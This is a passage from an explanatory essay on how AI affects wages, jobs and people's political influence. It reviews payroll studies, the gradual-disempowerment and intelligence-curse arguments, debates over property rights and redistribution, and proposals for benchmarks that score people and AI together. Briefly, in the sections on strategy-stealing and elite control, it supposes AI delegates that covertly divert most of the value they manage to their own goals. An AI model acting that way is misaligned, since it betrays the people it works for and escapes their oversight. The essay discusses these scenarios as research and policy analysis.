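Changes in who does the work can't easily explain the lower wages. Juniors usually earn less than seniors, so when firms stop hiring them, the average wage in the occupation rises. If that happened in the 11 exposed occupations, pay for workers with a given level of experience did even worse than the study suggests. But with so few occupations, the simplest explanation is that the estimate is unreliable.

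Daron Acemoglu also sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected the wages of any industry or group, according to 凤凰网科技. He does see growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. The United States has a flexible labour market and a relatively weak safety net, so people who can't afford to stay unemployed accept worse offers. For that reason, he thinks AI's effects there may eventually appear more in pay than in the number of jobs.

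Pay has been weak across the US economy. Real wages fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026, and labour's share of non-farm business output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI may have contributed, but labour's share has been falling for decades. Wage growth has also slowed after an unusual surge during the pandemic, and much recent hiring has been in lower-paid work such as restaurants and health care, which pulls down the average.

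### What people use AI for

Data on whether people use AI to replace their work or to improve it might help predict who will gain. The Anthropic Economic Index provides such data by sorting conversations with Claude into "automative" ones, such as having Claude write a whole program, and "augmentative" ones, such as asking it for help understanding a bug.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the index with their payroll data. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations whose automation share was one standard deviation higher. This association weakened steadily with age. Among older workers, more augmentative use was associated with slightly faster employment growth, with a difference of 2.4 points at ages 41 to 49. The pattern appeared both in the index's March 2025 release and in the combined data from three later releases, up to April 2026.

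This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI itself is involved, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt young people mainly in jobs where people delegate whole tasks to AI. The comparison also adjusts for each occupation's overall use of Claude, which matters because occupations that use Claude more also automate more. The average occupation in the group with the highest automation share accounts for 0.73% of conversations, compared with 0.05% in the lowest group.

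But the labels describe conversations, and a conversation can help a person without making her more valuable to her employer. Suppose an analyst has ten conversations with Claude for each report. In nine she asks for explanations and criticism, and in the tenth she has it draw all the charts. The index would call 90% of her use augmentative. If analysts like her now finish each report in half the time and clients want no more reports than before, her firm needs half as many analysts. Yet the one automative conversation might free her time for work that clients will pay more for.

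A high augmentation share is not evidence of economic complementarity, which depends on whether more AI raises the marginal product of a worker's labour. It isn't evidence of team synergy either, because nobody tested what Claude would have done alone.

Chat logs also make it hard to tell whose work AI is doing. Bick and colleagues find that classifications based on chat logs tend to put conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. A request to shorten an email, for example, could come from a nurse or a lawyer. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) avoids some of this guesswork by linking messages from ChatGPT's business version to employees' job titles, and finds that use is broad but uneven. These records still leave out people who don't use AI, and they can't show whether a firm would hire more or fewer people in a job if AI improved.

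### How readily AI replaces people

A reliable estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work, would help settle how AI affects workers' share of income. Economists have many estimates for older kinds of capital. Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 between capital and labour in US manufacturing. They measured how factories' use of capital varies with local wages, then adjusted for customers switching between factories. If the same range applied to AI, workers' share of income would rise as AI became abundant.

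It probably doesn't apply, because a factory's capital is mostly buildings and machines that need people to run them. In the earlier model with physical capital, their estimate is closer to σ_o, the elasticity between physical capital and cognitive work. The manufacturing evidence therefore helps locate the threshold that σ must stay below for more AI to raise wages, but it can't show whether σ is below that threshold.

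The factories in that study also chose among machines that already existed. The range of tasks AI can do keeps growing, and each new task gives firms another way to replace people. Even a perfectly measured elasticity could therefore be too low a year later.

Evidence on other kinds of automation is less encouraging. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo on industrial robots in the United States, which found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the local population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Robots evidently replaced more work than they created in the places that used them. These effects on employment and wages don't give a value for σ, though.

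In principle, one could estimate σ for AI from firms' spending on AI and on people. If the price of a given amount of AI work falls to a tenth and wages stay the same, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on people changes by a factor of 10^(σ − 1).

| Change in AI spending relative to payroll | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Falls to about a third | 0.5 |
| Stays the same | 1 |
| Rises tenfold | 2 |

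Spending on AI has risen sharply while its price has fallen steeply. Estimating σ from these two trends alone gives too high a number, although they suggest a value well above 1. Spending would have risen even if the price had stayed the same, because AI can do things it couldn't do before and firms are still learning to use it.

The nearest thing to direct evidence is *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which finds that firms are replacing spending on labour with spending on AI, for 4 to 5% of the cost. This shows that AI is a very cheap substitute for some paid work, but it doesn't measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) for cognitive work as a whole. According to the paper, demand for people who deploy and maintain AI could also grow faster than firms replace other workers.

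A better estimate would require comparing firms that can use the same models and differ only in the price they pay for them. It would also require tracking how much human work these firms buy over several years, because the firms that have cut back so far have done so mainly by not hiring.

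## From valuable work to influence

Payroll records track whether people have kept their jobs and pay, but they don't measure people's influence over firms and governments. A pensioner who stopped working 20 years ago can still vote, own shares and take the government to court. But some researchers think that people's influence ultimately depends on others needing their work, and that they would lose most of it if AI made that work worthless.

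*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Firms would hand decisions to AI because their rivals did, and governments would automate their armies for the same reason. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues more narrowly that powerful people and organisations will stop investing in ordinary people once their own income comes from AI. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens poorly.

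The two works share an argument with four premises:

1. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI becomes a competitive alternative to people in the roles that supply these.
3. Firms and governments then have less reason to serve people.
4. Ownership, votes and laws don't make up for the loss.

If all four are true, most people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

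### An employee, a shareholder and a lucky few

Uplift, income and influence are easy to confuse, and three invented cases help to separate them.

An analyst writes ten times as many reports with AI as without it, but so would any of the 1,000 people who applied for her job. If she refuses to write a misleading report, the firm can replace her the next day. Her tenfold uplift therefore gives her no influence over the firm. All the analysts together would have some influence if they could agree to refuse, but only while the firm still needs people to write reports.

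Someone whose work has no value to others can still have influence if he owns capital. Imagine a man with no skills who inherits $10 million of shares in AI companies. AI doesn't help him do anything, so he gets no uplift, and nobody would pay for his work. But at a dividend of 5% he receives $500,000 a year. He can give some of this to political campaigns, and he can vote at shareholder meetings. His influence depends on courts and police who protect his claim to the shares. The data centres would keep running if a government took his shares, whereas a government that drives a farmer off her land loses the harvest unless it finds another farmer.

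In the third case, AI makes 1% of a country's people 1,000 times as productive and does nothing for the rest. If everyone used to produce one unit, output per person is now

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11

and the lucky 1% produce 91% of it. Suppose that neither AI nor anyone else can replace them. Human work is then as essential as ever, but a government could protect 91% of its tax base by pleasing one person in a hundred. If AI had instead made everyone 11 times as productive, total output would be the same, and the government would have to worry about losing anyone's cooperation.

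| Case | Uplift | Income | What others lose if the person stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with 1,000 possible replacements | Tenfold | Depends on the competition for her job | Almost nothing |
| Shareholder with no skills | None | $500,000 a year | Nothing right away, though investors may take fright |
| One of the uplifted 1% | Thousandfold | Probably very high | A lot |
| One of the other 99% | None | Same work as before | Very little |

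Uplift therefore blocks the second premise only if AI helps many people and they remain hard to replace. Drago and Laine cite a historical parallel from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield and held power. Iron also made fighters more capable, and it was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariot elite, power spread out and economic inequality fell.

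### Why a government pays for schools

The first and third premises concern incentives. Suppose, for example, that a country's output is $1,000 billion a year, wages are $600 billion, and the government takes 30% of wages in tax. Schools cost $10 billion a year and account for a tenth of all wages, or $60 billion. The tax on those wages is $18 billion, which is $8 billion more than the schools cost.

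Then AI doubles output to $2,000 billion while wages fall to $200 billion. If schools still account for a tenth of wages, they bring in $6 billion, and the government loses $4 billion a year on them. But it can afford them more easily than before, because their cost has dropped from 1% of output to 0.5%.

So the third premise is plausible if we consider only money, but states also have other reasons to run schools. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries: moral and political ideas changed, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states gained from having free and educated citizens. AI would make societies richer still, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict. AI would remove only the third reason, so how much people would lose depends on how much of their good treatment came from that reason.

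David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks Western states have treated people well for 200 or 300 years mostly because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. In his account, states that gave people freedom, property and education grew faster and became stronger than the others.

### How good the historical evidence is

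Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes and soldiers. They add that even autocracies had to educate their workers, which they think helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. The timing also fits, since liberal democracy spread around the time of the Industrial Revolution. But literacy, wealth and political ideas were changing at the same time, and we can't tell which change mattered most from a handful of countries that also copied each other.

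History suggests that doing valuable work isn't enough to secure rights. Enslaved people in the American South did extremely valuable work, which gave their owners a reason to deny them rights. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the 14th century, peasants in much of western Europe escaped serfdom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later imposed it more harshly. Valuable work seems to help people politically only if they can withhold it or take it elsewhere.

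Countries that rely on oil revenue come closest to a test of the third premise, because their governments depend less on taxing people. According to Drago and Laine, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person.

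Drago and Laine also quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to buy support with public services.

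This evidence supports the claim that outside income can weaken democracy where it is already weak. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when work loses its value, because oil gives a government another source of money without making its citizens any worse at their jobs. The comparison with Oman also shows that people can be well provided for without having political influence, since Omanis got excellent public services from a ruler they could not vote out.

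The effect of AI could be milder or harsher than that of oil. Unlike oil, AI could make everything cheaper, including the things poor people buy. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, and they know that the oil may run out. Drago and Laine expect the threat of revolt to protect people much less once a government has AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

They also suggest a warning sign that anyone can check, which is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI companies approaches those of oil, governments will have much less financial reason to look after workers.

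### The roles AI would have to fill

Lasting complementarity would make the second premise false. If σ stays below 1 for people and AI, nothing can be produced without people, so every government would need their cooperation. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all rest on the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed people, the second premise would stay false.

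But complementarity in the labour market would protect only some of the roles that give people influence. Kulveit and colleagues discuss three areas in which states depend on citizens.

| What people supply | How it limits those in power | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work and taxes | Governments lose revenue if people strike, emigrate or do badly | Taxes on AI profits |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a hated government fall | AI surveillance and autonomous weapons |
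| Lawmakers, judges and officials | They apply rules with discretion and can object to abuses | AI that drafts, interprets and applies the law |

A country could have full employment and an automated army. Its workers could still strike, but its rulers would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on the strikers. Conversely, a state might keep human soldiers and judges by law long after most people had lost their jobs.

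Jobs that survive because customers want a person do particularly little to protect people's influence. Restrepo's model assumes that the economy can grow without supplementary work. If concerts are work of this kind, a pianist can earn a good living, but a strike by every pianist in the country would do the government almost no harm. Drago and Laine raise a similar problem with teaching. Most parents may prefer a human teacher, but that does not give a government a reason to pay for one.

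### Whether owning AI is enough

The fourth premise has attracted the most criticism. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, sets out the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He grants that people may no longer earn wages. But if AI systems don't earn wages either, he argues, all income goes to owners of capital, and those owners are human. Like the shareholder in the second case, they don't need any skill of their own, because they can have AI invest their capital for them.

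Davidson also considers what happens if AI systems do earn and keep money. Anyone can quickly make more copies of an AI, so competition may push its pay down to the cost of running it, which would leave it nothing to save. If it still earns more than that, people can tax it at more than 50%. One reply to his post is that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, and use the surplus to grow. Another is that taxing a machine's income may be as hard as taxing a corporation's, because a machine could pass off its own consumption as business spending.

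Kulveit replies that property rights look secure in Britain and the United States only because the state enforces them, so people who live on capital or redistribution depend on it more heavily. Davidson answers that property already depends completely on the state. Another reply is that when the state's protection fails, someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension might.

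Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize is more hopeful about property. He argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that people could live entirely off their property, even if AI systems had no use for their work, because taking it might damage capital markets in general. Once expropriation becomes normal, he argues in *The case for AI property rights*, everyone has to fear being next. He therefore wants AI systems to own property too, so that they have a stake in the legal order.

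His argument is strongest when nobody can tell whose property would be taken next. Governments have often taken the property of one ethnic group or class while leaving everyone else's alone, and "people who produce nothing" might be an easy group to single out. The proposal also has a drawback for human owners. If AI systems can own and accumulate capital, the human share of it may shrink even without theft.

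Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy to illustrate how owners can lose out. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says in the same interview, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they even ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. Kings went from absolute power to ceremonial roles.

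The comparison works better as a warning about which assets to hold than about ownership in general. Aristocrats owned land while the growth came from factories. Someone who owns shares in AI companies and data centres is more like a factory owner, while someone whose wealth is a house and a government bond is closer to the aristocrat. Ordinary people can't always choose which assets they hold. One reply to Davidson noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson answers that such rules favour people who are allowed to invest over those who aren't, which would concentrate wealth among people without transferring it to AI.

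Another commenter objects that the kings' power didn't slip away unnoticed. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew this history. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders. But Britain's monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it. Kulveit points out that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has little say in how it is spent.

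Duvenaud calls the step about property one of the "fuzzier parts" of his story. He accepts that keeping people alive would be very cheap and that they might collect a small rent forever. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce. By then, an acre that supports one family could perhaps be used to run millions of digital minds, and the family's claim to it could seem selfish.

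### Sharing out the income

Even if property rights hold, they protect only people who own property. Growiec and colleagues report that the Gini coefficient for ownership of public shares in the United States exceeds 0.9, so shares are held even more unequally than wealth as a whole. Davidson also expects ownership to be very concentrated. As labour's share of income falls, most people would need payments from the state or a stake in the capital.

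Growiec and colleagues compare universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. Suppose capital earns $100 per person in the first year and its earnings grow by 10% a year. Over 20 years, a fixed payment of $20 falls from 20% of those earnings to 3%, while a right to 20% of the earnings grows from $20 to about $135.

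A government could get the same result by linking basic income to the earnings of capital, but the owners who pay for it would have a reason to lobby against the link. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect the incentives to be better if people hold a share of the capital itself. They say these holdings must not be transferable, because otherwise some people would sell theirs and ownership would become concentrated again.

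Barring people from selling their shares makes sense for securing their income, but it limits their influence. A person who can't sell her share can't threaten to sell it, and if a public fund holds all the shares, its managers cast the votes at company meetings. She could have a secure income and still have no say in what the companies do. Davidson suggests a slightly different scheme, in which the state would tax AI, give everyone money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People would then own their investments directly, and the state wouldn't have to redistribute again every year.

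The choice of what to tax also matters. A tax on AI services, such as one on each token a model produces, could reduce inequality at first. But Growiec and colleagues expect software to become so abundant that its share of income tends to zero, while physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the bottleneck and receives nearly all income. A tax on tokens would then raise very little relative to the size of the economy. A tax on chips and robots would still work unless their owners moved them abroad, which is one reason such taxes may need international agreement.

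Countries without leading AI companies have a harder problem, because foreigners may own most of the AI their citizens use. In Growiec and colleagues' equations, profits that go to foreigners have the same effect on a country's people as profits that AI systems keep for themselves. Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which AI respects human property but accumulates capital much faster than people do. Inequality among people could then decline while the human part of the economy shrinks towards nothing, so falling inequality would be a misleading sign of how people as a whole were doing.

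Kulveit and colleagues' more basic objection is that redistribution solves an economic problem by making people depend on the state. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs them to prosper, but if it instead pays them an income, it has leverage over them because it can threaten to stop.

Duvenaud thinks this would also make politics nastier. When people earn their own living, a neighbour's success usually does them little harm. If everyone's basic income comes from a fixed budget, one group's gain is another group's loss, and people without jobs have plenty of time to fight over the money. A government facing millions of full-time activists might restrict protest just to keep functioning. He admits the budget may not be fixed, since people could join forces to demand a larger one. With AI to help them organise, such a campaign might be very effective, but that would also give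 the government more reason to suppress it.

### Copying what works

People who own some capital and have AI delegates that faithfully manage it might be able to keep their share of influence without doing any work. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines a reason to think so, which is the assumption that whatever strategy an AI with other goals could use to gain influence, people with similar resources and aligned AI could use a similar one.

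The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, split evenly among 99 groups, and an AI with alien goals controls the other 1%. If every group can do whatever the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people as a whole should keep about 99%. They don't need to work or be clever, because their delegates can copy any strategy that succeeds.

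This protects a share of the resources people already have, but a person's ability to work stops being a resource once AI can do the work more cheaply. People also have to spend money to live. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, other owners reinvest all their returns, and a person with no wage spends $50,000 a year. Her spending uses up the return on $250,000, so only her wealth above that amount can grow.

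| Starting wealth | Wealth after 20 years | Share of all capital, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $374 million | 98% |
| $1 million | $29 million | 76% |
| $300,000 | $2.2 million | 19% |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | 3% |
| $200,000 | Nothing left in year 9 | 0% |

The millionaire keeps three quarters of her share. The person with $300,000 becomes seven times as rich but loses four fifths of her share, which is a mild case of relative disempowerment. The person with $200,000 runs out of money. A return of 20% is generous. At 5%, anyone who spends $50,000 a year needs $1 million just to keep their capital from shrinking. So under this assumption, people with a lot of capital have some hope, but those who have only their work to sell have none.

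Rich people can also end up without influence. Their AI delegates might not be fully aligned. In the worst case Davidson can construct, people have to use AI systems that give them a tiny bit of value and divert over 99% to the systems' own goals, because anyone who refuses falls behind. Even aligned delegates may be slower if they have to check that their owner understands and approves each step. People also need clean air and a habitable climate, so an opponent without those needs can take risks and make threats that people can't.

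Some kinds of influence don't come from accumulating wealth. Davidson points out that in a vote, a minority can't copy the majority's strategy. If a vote decides what humanity does with the resources of space, the 1% who invested wisely may lose. This is an advantage of democracy for people without capital, because their votes count the same however little they own, provided the government still has to respect the result.

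### A few people, or nobody

Davidson accepts much of the argument as it applies to most people, but rejects the conclusion that everyone would lose power. If AI does what its developers want, he can't see how the heads of the leading AI companies and of the American and Chinese governments would lose control against their will. There are few of them, they could ask truthful AI where events were heading, and they would have strong reasons to reach an agreement. He guesses that all people losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

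Kulveit replies that a few dozen people don't really control a state. The person at the top often serves the institution more than it serves her. If government AI is loyal to the institution, officials may end up approving decisions they neither made nor understood. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. Another reply is that leaders might knowingly accept a bad deal, such as a century of wealth and power in exchange for leaving their AI unconstrained afterwards. Leaders who want to stop the race may also fail to agree on how to divide the benefits of stopping.

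Davidson has the stronger argument on whether the most powerful people would lose out. As Duvenaud says, the world wars show that leaders can fail to avoid a disaster they see coming, but that is weak evidence that all of them would lose power for good. For everyone else, the dispute matters less than it seems. Drago and Laine's argument doesn't depend on the elite losing influence, and both sides of the dispute describe a future in which the analyst and nearly everyone she knows have lost theirs.

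Davidson's other objection, which could help ordinary people more, is that handing decisions to aligned AI may be a very good idea, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Handing over decisions need not reduce people's influence, if influence means that institutions respond to their interests. A client who lets a good lawyer make nearly all the decisions has more influence over the outcome of her case than someone who argues it herself, although the client can also dismiss the lawyer.

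It is unclear whether people could dismiss an AI that runs their government, or whether their own AI would help them try. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let ordinary people have AI that could organise a really effective protest. Officials might keep AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else gets a restricted version. Good advice may also go unused. One person replying to Davidson asks why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers when better ones are available.

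Finally, Davidson and Duvenaud disagree about timing. Davidson thinks much of this work can wait, because a gradual loss of influence would be visible as it happened, people would understand it better by then, and they could use powerful AI to respond. Duvenaud wants better institutions for forecasting and coordination in place while people still have the power to insist on them.

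## Whether more uplift is worth having before full automation

Even if AI ends up doing all cognitive work better without people, there may first be some years in which AI beats people but people with AI do better still. In chess this period lasted about a decade. People could use such years to build the institutions Duvenaud wants, while they still have the power to insist on them. AI developers could also try to prolong the period by designing systems that work well with people. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much time it would gain and on how using AI changes the people it helps.

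### Douglas and Greenblatt on the last useful years

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of ideas for reducing the danger that paper describes. One was to build AI that complements people. He suggested benchmarks for people and AI working together, better interfaces along the lines of the AI code editor Cursor, and research on how talking to AI affects its users. He wants people to get more uplift sooner and become redundant later, because the time in between seems to him "a particularly crucial window for doing useful things".

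Ryan Greenblatt, who works mainly on the risk of misaligned AI, disagreed in the comments and in his own post, *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). He asked why a bit more uplift would help if full automation followed soon anyway. Their disagreement depends on seven premises, each of which evidence could support or undermine.

| Premise | Whose | What would test it |
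|---|---|---|
| People with AI will beat AI alone for some time after AI beats people | Douglas | Experiments that also score the AI alone, repeated with each new model |
| That time is unusually valuable | Douglas | Whether people use it for things that still matter afterwards |
| Better tools for working with people can prolong it | Douglas | Whether pairs with such tools stay ahead of the AI for longer |
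| Developers build autonomous agents partly because they are an obvious target | Douglas | Whether investment moves when good alternatives appear |
| Full automation comes soon, so any delay is small | Greenblatt | How quickly AI goes from helping with a task to doing it alone |
| Uplift protects people little if AI companies keep control and it doesn't spread | Greenblatt | Who can use the best models, and on what terms |
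| The best way to get more uplift is to make AI more capable in general | Greenblatt | Whether a developer can raise the pair's score without raising the AI's own |

The last premise matters most, because if it is true, efforts to help people also speed up their replacement. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o raised people's scores more than the weaker Llama did, which gives the premise some support. But this compares only two models, and neither was trained specifically to work with people.

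Greenblatt's worry about concentration has weaker support so far. In the customer support study, the least skilled agents gained the most, so uplift can spread widely among workers in the same job, though this doesn't settle who will get the most powerful systems.

The two also disagree about Cursor. Douglas wants more tools like it because people steer the AI closely while they write code. Greenblatt thinks it doesn't help with this problem, because firms already have huge incentives to make people using AI more productive, and a popular product attracts more money to AI in general.

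Douglas conceded that more uplift could make the problem worse in some ways, but guessed that a solution would need it. Neither Douglas nor Greenblatt was very confident. Douglas claimed only that the work was neglected, not that it was the most important work available, and Greenblatt wrote his post in about an hour and a half.

### The case for steering

The best-known argument for steering AI towards helping people comes from Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022), published before ChatGPT. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people couldn't tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that this is a bad goal because a machine that imitates people well is a good substitute for them. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines, a situation he calls the Turing trap.

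Brynjolfsson thinks three groups push further towards automation than is good for society. Researchers like to copy human skills because they already know those skills are possible. Managers can use a machine for a single task without reorganising the business, and labour is usually their largest cost. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. He wants to remove these incentives without slowing technology down.

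Suppose a worker would do a job for $80,000 a year, and taxes on labour add 25%, raising the firm's cost to $100,000. An AI system would do the same job with $90,000 of chips, electricity and software, and taxes on it add 5%, raising its cost to $94,500. The tax difference leads the firm to choose the AI system even though it costs $10,000 more before tax. Equal tax rates would save the worker's job. But if the AI system cost $9,000 before tax, the government would have to tax it at more than 1,000% to make her the cheaper choice. Equalising tax rates can therefore protect workers only while they and AI cost about the same, and the cost of AI is falling fast.

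Brynjolfsson also argues that helping people creates more value in the long run than automating their work. If engineers had automated everything the ancient Greeks did, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and bloodletting, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new goods, and 60% of American workers now have occupations that didn't exist in 1940. This is a good argument for inventing new things, but a weaker one for expecting people to make them. New goods needed workers in the past partly because no machine could learn a new job, and an AI that learns new tasks as quickly as people do would remove that reason.

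*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) makes the more practical argument that tools designed to replace people often work badly with them. Its main example is CheXpert, an AI system that reads chest X-rays better than two thirds of radiologists. In an experiment, CheXpert didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. Its designers had built it to read X-rays by itself, without the patient histories that radiologists rely on. It also couldn't explain or discuss its answers, so a radiologist who disagreed could only accept or reject them.

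Their other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with little recent practice. They stalled a plane that was in good condition. A head-up display, by contrast, shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Autor and Manyika report that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the plane lands itself.

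They recommend collaboration only where full automation isn't yet possible, so their argument applies for a limited time. Drivers, for example, don't want to collaborate with an automatic gearbox. In August 2025 they expected AI to fall short of full automation for most of the next decade. If full automation takes three years instead, a hospital has much less reason to pay for a system designed around its radiologists.

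### Scoring people and AI together

Most benchmarks test AI alone, so developers compete to build AI that works alone. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Designers of these tests must decide who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the pair's performance as a production function,

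Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget, L is minutes of human time, and f depends on the model. Setting K to zero gives the person's score without AI, and setting L to zero gives the AI's score alone. The derivative ∂f/∂L is what another minute of human time adds. This is the marginal product of labour from the economic models, measured on a single task.

Much depends on which number developers compete on. Suppose a person scores 50 without AI, and there are three models to choose from.

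| Model | AI alone | Person with AI | Uplift ratio | What the person adds to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 1.6 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 88 | 1.76 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 75 | 1.5 | 55 |

Ranking the models by team score or by uplift puts model B first, even though the person adds little to what it can do alone. Such a ranking would reward developers for general capability, as Greenblatt fears. Ranking them by what the person adds puts model C first, even though it is the worst on every other measure, and a developer could rise in that ranking by making the AI worse at working alone. A useful benchmark would have to report all of these numbers, and buyers would have to care about more than the team score.

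*CentaurEval* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using programming projects that current AI agents rarely solve alone and that would take a person too long by hand. This lets researchers see which models work well with people. It can't show how common such projects are, because the designers picked projects that need both a person and an AI. They will also have to replace a project whenever a new model can finish it alone.

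The most detailed proposal of 2026 comes from *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, by Jan Kulveit, Gavin Leech, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Douglas. The first benchmark they propose would use real problems from open-source software projects. Some would go to people alone, some to AI alone, and some to people with AI, working at the same time or taking turns. The researchers would record how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would also test people's unaided skill before and after, so a tool that got more done but left its users worse at programming wouldn't look like a success.

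The obvious obstacle to testing with people is the time and money it takes. Developers can rerun an automatic test in minutes, but they have to recruit, train and pay participants. The proposal would therefore use automatic tests for screening, AI models that imitate human users for the next stage, and real participants only for systems close to release.

### Why developers might automate anyway

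Imitation users could undermine the project, because an AI that imitates a human collaborator well enough to replace her in a test may also be able to replace her at work. The proposal also asks researchers to publish records of people and AI working together, including their failures. These records would show where people correct AI, which could help developers make those corrections unnecessary.

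Brynjolfsson explains that knowledge in a person's head gives her power. It stays with her when she leaves, so a firm that needs it has to pay her and listen to her. Once the knowledge is digital, the firm can own it, copy it and sell it. Tools that help people could speed up this transfer because they record what experts do, though how much such records have sped up automation is unknown. Douglas hopes the same data can lead to a better outcome. He thinks more examples of people and AI working together in a healthy way might help developers build friendlier AI, but he isn't sure.

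Buyers may also want replacement more than uplift. One reply to Greenblatt's post attributes over 99% of AI's value to full automation, because people otherwise have to handle a long tail of unusual cases. But full automation adds much less for a firm with 100 analysts that wants the same number of reports as before. A tool that doubles the analysts' output lets the firm do without half of them, and one that makes them ten times as productive saves 90% of the payroll, which leaves only 10% for full automation to save.

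The claim is more plausible for a firm that wants to grow. With a tenfold uplift, its 100 analysts can do the work of 1,000. If the firm fully automates the work and can afford the compute, it could do the work of 100,000 analysts, so the tool would provide only 1% as much output as full automation. Steering therefore has better prospects in work where demand is limited, such as auditing a fixed number of companies, than in work that firms would expand a hundredfold if they could.

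Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, also replied to Greenblatt. He thinks the race towards autonomous AI is about 50% a product of culture and past choices, rather than the 5% one would expect if it were simply the obvious thing to build. He believes computers would be much harder to use today if Steve Jobs had never lived, and that the way people work with AI is similarly open to influence. His opponent in the thread answers that large amounts of compute and general learning methods keep working best, whatever researchers would prefer. Both positions are guesses, since nobody can test how computing would have developed under different choices.

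Developers have shown little sign so far of changing direction. Academics have taken up the idea of centaur evaluations. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on real jobs, cites the argument for them and involves people in the assessment. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its own as still "being prepared", and the big AI companies continue to advertise how much their agents can do unaided.

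The most encouraging figure is from the Anthropic Economic Index, where the share of uses classed as augmenting people rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%, according to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. The share reflects how people use Claude, and new kinds of users could have raised it without any change in how Anthropic trains its models.

### What happens to people's skills

Steering would achieve less if using AI made people worse at the work. The clearest evidence on whether this happens comes from experiments that give some people AI and then test everyone without it.

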